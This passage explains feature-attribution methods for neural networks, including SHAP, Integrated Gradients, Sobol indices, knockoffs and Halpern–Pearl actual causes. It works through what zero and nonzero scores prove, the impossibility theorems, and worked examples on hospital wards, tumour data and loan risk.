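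Some of these differences disappear under certain conditions. If an experimenter assigns an input at random, the input by itself carries no information about the outcome exactly when intervening on it has no effect. If the outcome is an exact, smooth function of the inputs, and the other inputs never determine a given input, then the function does not depend on that input if it adds no information about the outcome beyond the others. Real data usually fail these last conditions because they contain noise, and often near-duplicate inputs as well.

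Raskutti and colleagues apply the same definitions to fairness. If schooling were a protected attribute, the network would meet one fairness standard and fail two others. The slope of the test function for schooling is zero for everyone, which they treat as a form of individual fairness. The network fails demographic parity, which requires the score to be statistically independent of schooling, because the two have a correlation of 0.57. It also fails counterfactual fairness, which requires that intervening on schooling leaves the scores unchanged, because one more unit of schooling raises the average score by 0.8.

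### When a zero is proof

A method can be designed to detect one kind of irrelevance even though a zero score doesn't prove that the input is irrelevant in that sense. Raskutti and colleagues call the intended kind of irrelevance the method's target and treat what a zero score identifies as a separate question. The two match for a few methods. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), for example, retrains a model without an input and measures the loss of accuracy. With unlimited data, this loss is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant to that family of models.

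Most guarantees hold in only one direction. If a network ignores an input, Integrated Gradients gives that input a score of zero, because the slope with respect to it is zero everywhere along the path. But an input that affects the output can also score zero. For example, the function x·(2 − x) gets a score of zero at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, even though its output rises to 1 in the middle of the path, because its slope falls from 2 to −2 and the positive and negative halves cancel.

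The ACE has the same limitation. A flat curve doesn't prove that the function ignores the input, as Raskutti and colleagues show with the example of a product. They list partial dependence, which gives the same curve as the ACE apart from a constant, as a method with exact identification, but this is true only because they define its target as a flat average curve.

Their guarantee for causal Shapley values needs a similar correction. As printed, the formula in their Lemma 5 implies that an input has a Shapley value of zero if setting it alone never changes the average output. The test function is a counterexample: setting x1 alone always leaves the average output at 0, yet the Shapley value of x1 at u is 0.5, because x1 adds 1 once x2 is known. The lemma is correct under a stronger condition, which is used in the proof and also given in words in the lemma: setting the input must leave the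 average unchanged whichever other inputs have already been set.

Squaring prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling out. When the inputs are independent, a total Sobol index of zero shows that the input makes no difference to the output, except perhaps in cases with probability zero. A root mean square sensitivity of zero shows the same if the function has no jumps and the data have no gaps. If the data include low and high incomes but none in between, the sensitivity to income could be zero within each group even though the network scores the two groups differently.

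### A Shapley value of zero for every patient

Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the inputs with the smallest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can fail even if an input's marginal Shapley value is exactly zero at every data point. The paper uses a function on a ring-shaped cloud of points, but a simpler example with three hospital wards can show the same thing.

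Ward A takes only men, ward B takes only women, and ward C takes both. A quarter of the patients are men in A, a quarter are women in B, and the rest are men and women in C in equal numbers. A network gives these outputs:

| Ward | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −3 (never occurs) |
| B | −3 (never occurs) | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

For real patients, the output depends only on the ward, and its average is 0.5. For a woman in ward B, if we enter her ward first, the average becomes ½·1 + ½·(−3) = −1, a change of −1.5. If we enter her sex first, the average becomes −0.5, and adding the ward raises it to 1, a change of +1.5. The two changes average to zero, so the ward's Shapley value is zero. The same is true for the other patients, so each output's whole difference from the average is attributed to the patient's sex.

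The scores are zero only because the network's outputs for impossible patients offset its outputs for real ones. A woman in ward A would have a ward score of −2. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a function ignores an input across all combinations of the values that the inputs take separately if and only if the input's marginal Shapley value is zero at every such combination. If the function depends on the input anywhere among those combinations, the score is therefore always nonzero for at least one of them, though possibly one that no real patient has.

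The proposed remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the scores, so that the scores also cover impossible combinations of input values. A small average score then justifies dropping the input, even if the scores come from the approximate algorithm KernelSHAP. The drawback is that an analyst may keep an input that matters only for combinations no real patient could have.

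### Simulations, digits and tumours

Raskutti and colleagues compared methods on ten kinds of artificial data. Each dataset had 18 inputs, 12 of them pure noise. They drew seven datasets of each kind with 50, 500 and 5,000 cases. For methods that explain a given function, they used the true formula instead of a trained model. They then measured the share of each method's total importance that went to inputs irrelevant in a particular sense.

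In one dataset, three inputs determined the outcome and three others were near-copies of them. Correlation marked the copies as important. Knockoffs, a method that compares each input with an artificial double, reduced the copies' scores to zero. In another dataset, four inputs influenced the outcome only through two later ones. SAGE, which computes Shapley values for a model's accuracy, did worst at excluding those four, because they help predict the outcome whenever the later ones are missing.

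A variant called MinSHAP uses an input's smallest contribution instead of the average. It gave those four inputs zero importance, but it also gave zero to every input in the two datasets that consisted of interactions. An input that helps only together with its partner contributes nothing when that partner is absent, so its smallest contribution is zero.

Partial dependence did surprisingly well on products such as x1·x2, although its curve should be flat. The scoring is probably the reason. In a sample of 500 cases, the average of x2 typically differs from zero by about 0.04, which gives the curve for x1 a slight slope. Inputs that the true formula ignores get exactly zero, so all the importance, however small, goes to the right inputs. With a trained network, the noise inputs would also have slight slopes, so this advantage would probably shrink or disappear.

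Raskutti and colleagues explained a network's outputs for ten images of a handwritten zero, five that it recognised with the most confidence and five with the least. For the correctly recognised images, the maps from plain gradients and from input times gradient were almost blank because the output had saturated. Integrated Gradients still gave large scores for those images. The near-zero slopes were correct, even though the network had plainly used the pixels.

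They also applied 12 methods to data on 461 breast tumours, 362 of them ductal and 99 lobular, with 300 measurements of gene activity, microRNA and proteins. A random forest distinguished the two types with an area under the curve of 0.770, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MinSHAP gave all 300 measurements a score of zero. The typical measurement had a correlation of 0.72 with the one most similar to it, which means that few measurements were indispensable.

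Among the other 11 methods, 80.1% of the variation in the scores came from whether a method spread importance widely or concentrated it on a few measurements. Another 13.8% seemed to separate methods that respond to the shape of the function from those that assess what a measurement adds to the others. The protein beta-catenin scored high with Integrated Gradients because the predicted probability changed abruptly with its level, but knockoffs did not detect that it added anything. One microRNA had a nearly flat partial dependence curve but scored high with knockoffs and the lasso.

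This comparison is less controlled than the simulations. LOCO, SAGE and MinSHAP used a different model from the random forest, and methods such as correlation use no model, so some of the disagreement may be unrelated to the kind of irrelevance.

### What a high score adds

Integrated Gradients, the ACE and the marginal Shapley value always give zero to an input that the network ignores, so a non-zero score from any of them proves that the output depends on the input somewhere, barring calculation errors. Conditional Shapley values can be non-zero even for an ignored input, as with the score of 0.4 for schooling.

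A high score does not prove that the input is associated with the outcome. Suppose a network predicts blood pressure from two measurements, a person's dressed weight and the weight of their clothes. Body weight affects blood pressure but is not recorded, so the network learns to subtract the weight of the clothes from the dressed weight. The weight of the clothes then gets a substantial negative slope, although it has no association with blood pressure. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many methods that give suppressor variables non-zero scores, including gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP. The scores correctly describe the network, but they would mislead a doctor who read them as a list of risk factors.

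Cheng and colleagues offer a partial check for inputs of this kind. Under their assumptions, an input that is statistically independent of the outcome is not a direct cause, even if the model responds to it. The check would remove the clothes, but it assumes that effects never cancel in the data. When the two inputs of parity are fair coin tosses, each is a direct cause of the outcome but is still independent of it, so the check would wrongly remove both.

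### The impossibility theorems

A high score also may not show what would happen if the input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting this. Their theorems cover methods that satisfy two axioms, completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. The models must come from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

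Suppose an applicant knows only the attribution for income and wants to know whether slightly more income would raise the credit score. In a rich class of models, two networks can have the same attribution even though slightly more income would raise the score in one and not in the other. A rule that answers yes or no from the attribution alone gives the same answer for both networks, so it is wrong about one of them. In the worst case, its success rates on the two kinds of network add up to no more than 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

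The class of models has to be rich because the theorem fails for linear models. In a linear model, if income is 2 units above the baseline and has a score of 6, the slope for income must be 3. A flexible network can give income the same score with any slope near the applicant.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. By definition, the gradient gives the right answer for a small enough change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. They consider tasks such as finding a change that would reverse a decision and detecting reliance on a spurious feature.

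Unlike attributions, repeated runs also let us calculate the risk of an error. If 5% of the changes that interest the applicant would lower the score, the probability that a random sample of 100 changes includes none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

*Sum-of-Parts (2023)* responds that it is unsurprising if simple scores fail to describe a highly nonlinear function. It proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups instead of single inputs. In the test function, giving x1 and x2 a joint score of 1 would avoid having to divide their product between them. A person still has to choose the groups, or a network has to learn them.

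In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to gradients. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees. For instance, a slope of 2 at one point doesn't constrain the output one unit away. The slope becomes useful when we already know something else about the function. If we know that the slope changes by at most 1 per unit, the output must rise by between 1.5 and 2.5 over that unit.

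A claim about the data is harder to support than a claim about one trained model. *The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information. Suppose two equally accurate networks predict repayment, one mostly from schooling and the other mostly from job grade. A ranking that is faithful to each network changes from one to the other, while a stable ranking is wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the two inputs unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

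### Actual causes of one output

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of what caused a single event, called an actual cause. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, apply its 2015 version to neural networks. A set of inputs is an actual cause of an output if it meets three conditions:

1. The inputs had these values, and the output occurred.
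2. Giving the inputs other values would have changed the output, possibly while some other variables stay fixed at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

This can separate cases that average effects cannot. In the example of a conclusion with two premises, each premise had an average effect of 0.5 whether the conclusion needed both or only one. When both premises are present and the conclusion needs both, each premise is an actual cause. If either premise is enough, removing one changes nothing, so only the pair together is a cause.

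An actual cause can also have an ACE of zero. If a lender approves scores above 1.5, the person at u, who scores 2, is approved. Setting x1 to 0 would lower the score to 1, so x1 is an actual cause of the approval. Schooling is also an actual cause, even though the network ignores it, because average schooling would lower the person's job grade to 0.2 and the score to 1.2. Whether an input is an actual cause depends on which alternative values count, since a sufficiently extreme job grade could reverse almost any decision.

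Strobel and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only yes-or-no variables. In their example, a network gives a loan applicant a default risk of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and a negative cash flow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. Without the high expenses, the risk would be 0.41, so high expenses are an actual cause.

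Negative cash flow is also a cause, but only with unsecured exposure held fixed. In the causal model, removing this applicant's negative cash flow would create unsecured exposure, so an applicant who took the explanation as advice and corrected only the cash flow would still be a high risk. Strobel and colleagues note that a degree of responsibility can express this difference between expenses and cash flow. It is 1 divided by one more than the smallest number of variables that must be held fixed, which gives 1 for expenses and ½ for cash flow.

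When inputs depend on one another, a cause can contain fewer of them. Another applicant has a low income, high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. Low income alone is a cause of this applicant's high risk, because changing it also changes the expenses and cash flow. If the inputs were independent, every minimal cause would contain two inputs.

Finding all the causes takes a lot of computation, because each variable can be part of the cause, stay fixed or respond freely. With 28 variables, this gives up to 3²⁸ (about 2.3·10¹³) combinations. The algorithm calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output for many combinations at once and discards groups that cannot change the result. With 20 variables, it took a median of 5.8 seconds, compared with 92 seconds for checking every combination. It finished every test with up to 28 variables within three minutes, but none with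 34.

Of the 115 completed tests, 68.7% had several minimal causes, 13.0% had one and 18.3% had none. A method that reports only one reason for an output would therefore usually leave out others that are equally valid.

Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that selects households receiving American food assistance for a review of possible payment errors. They based their causal model of the inputs on the programme's regulations. The median number of causes per household was 23, and it rose to 50 when they treated the inputs as independent. According to their causal model, 14.9% of those causes were spurious. The case study covered only 11 households. Even 23 causes are too many for most people to use as an explanation.
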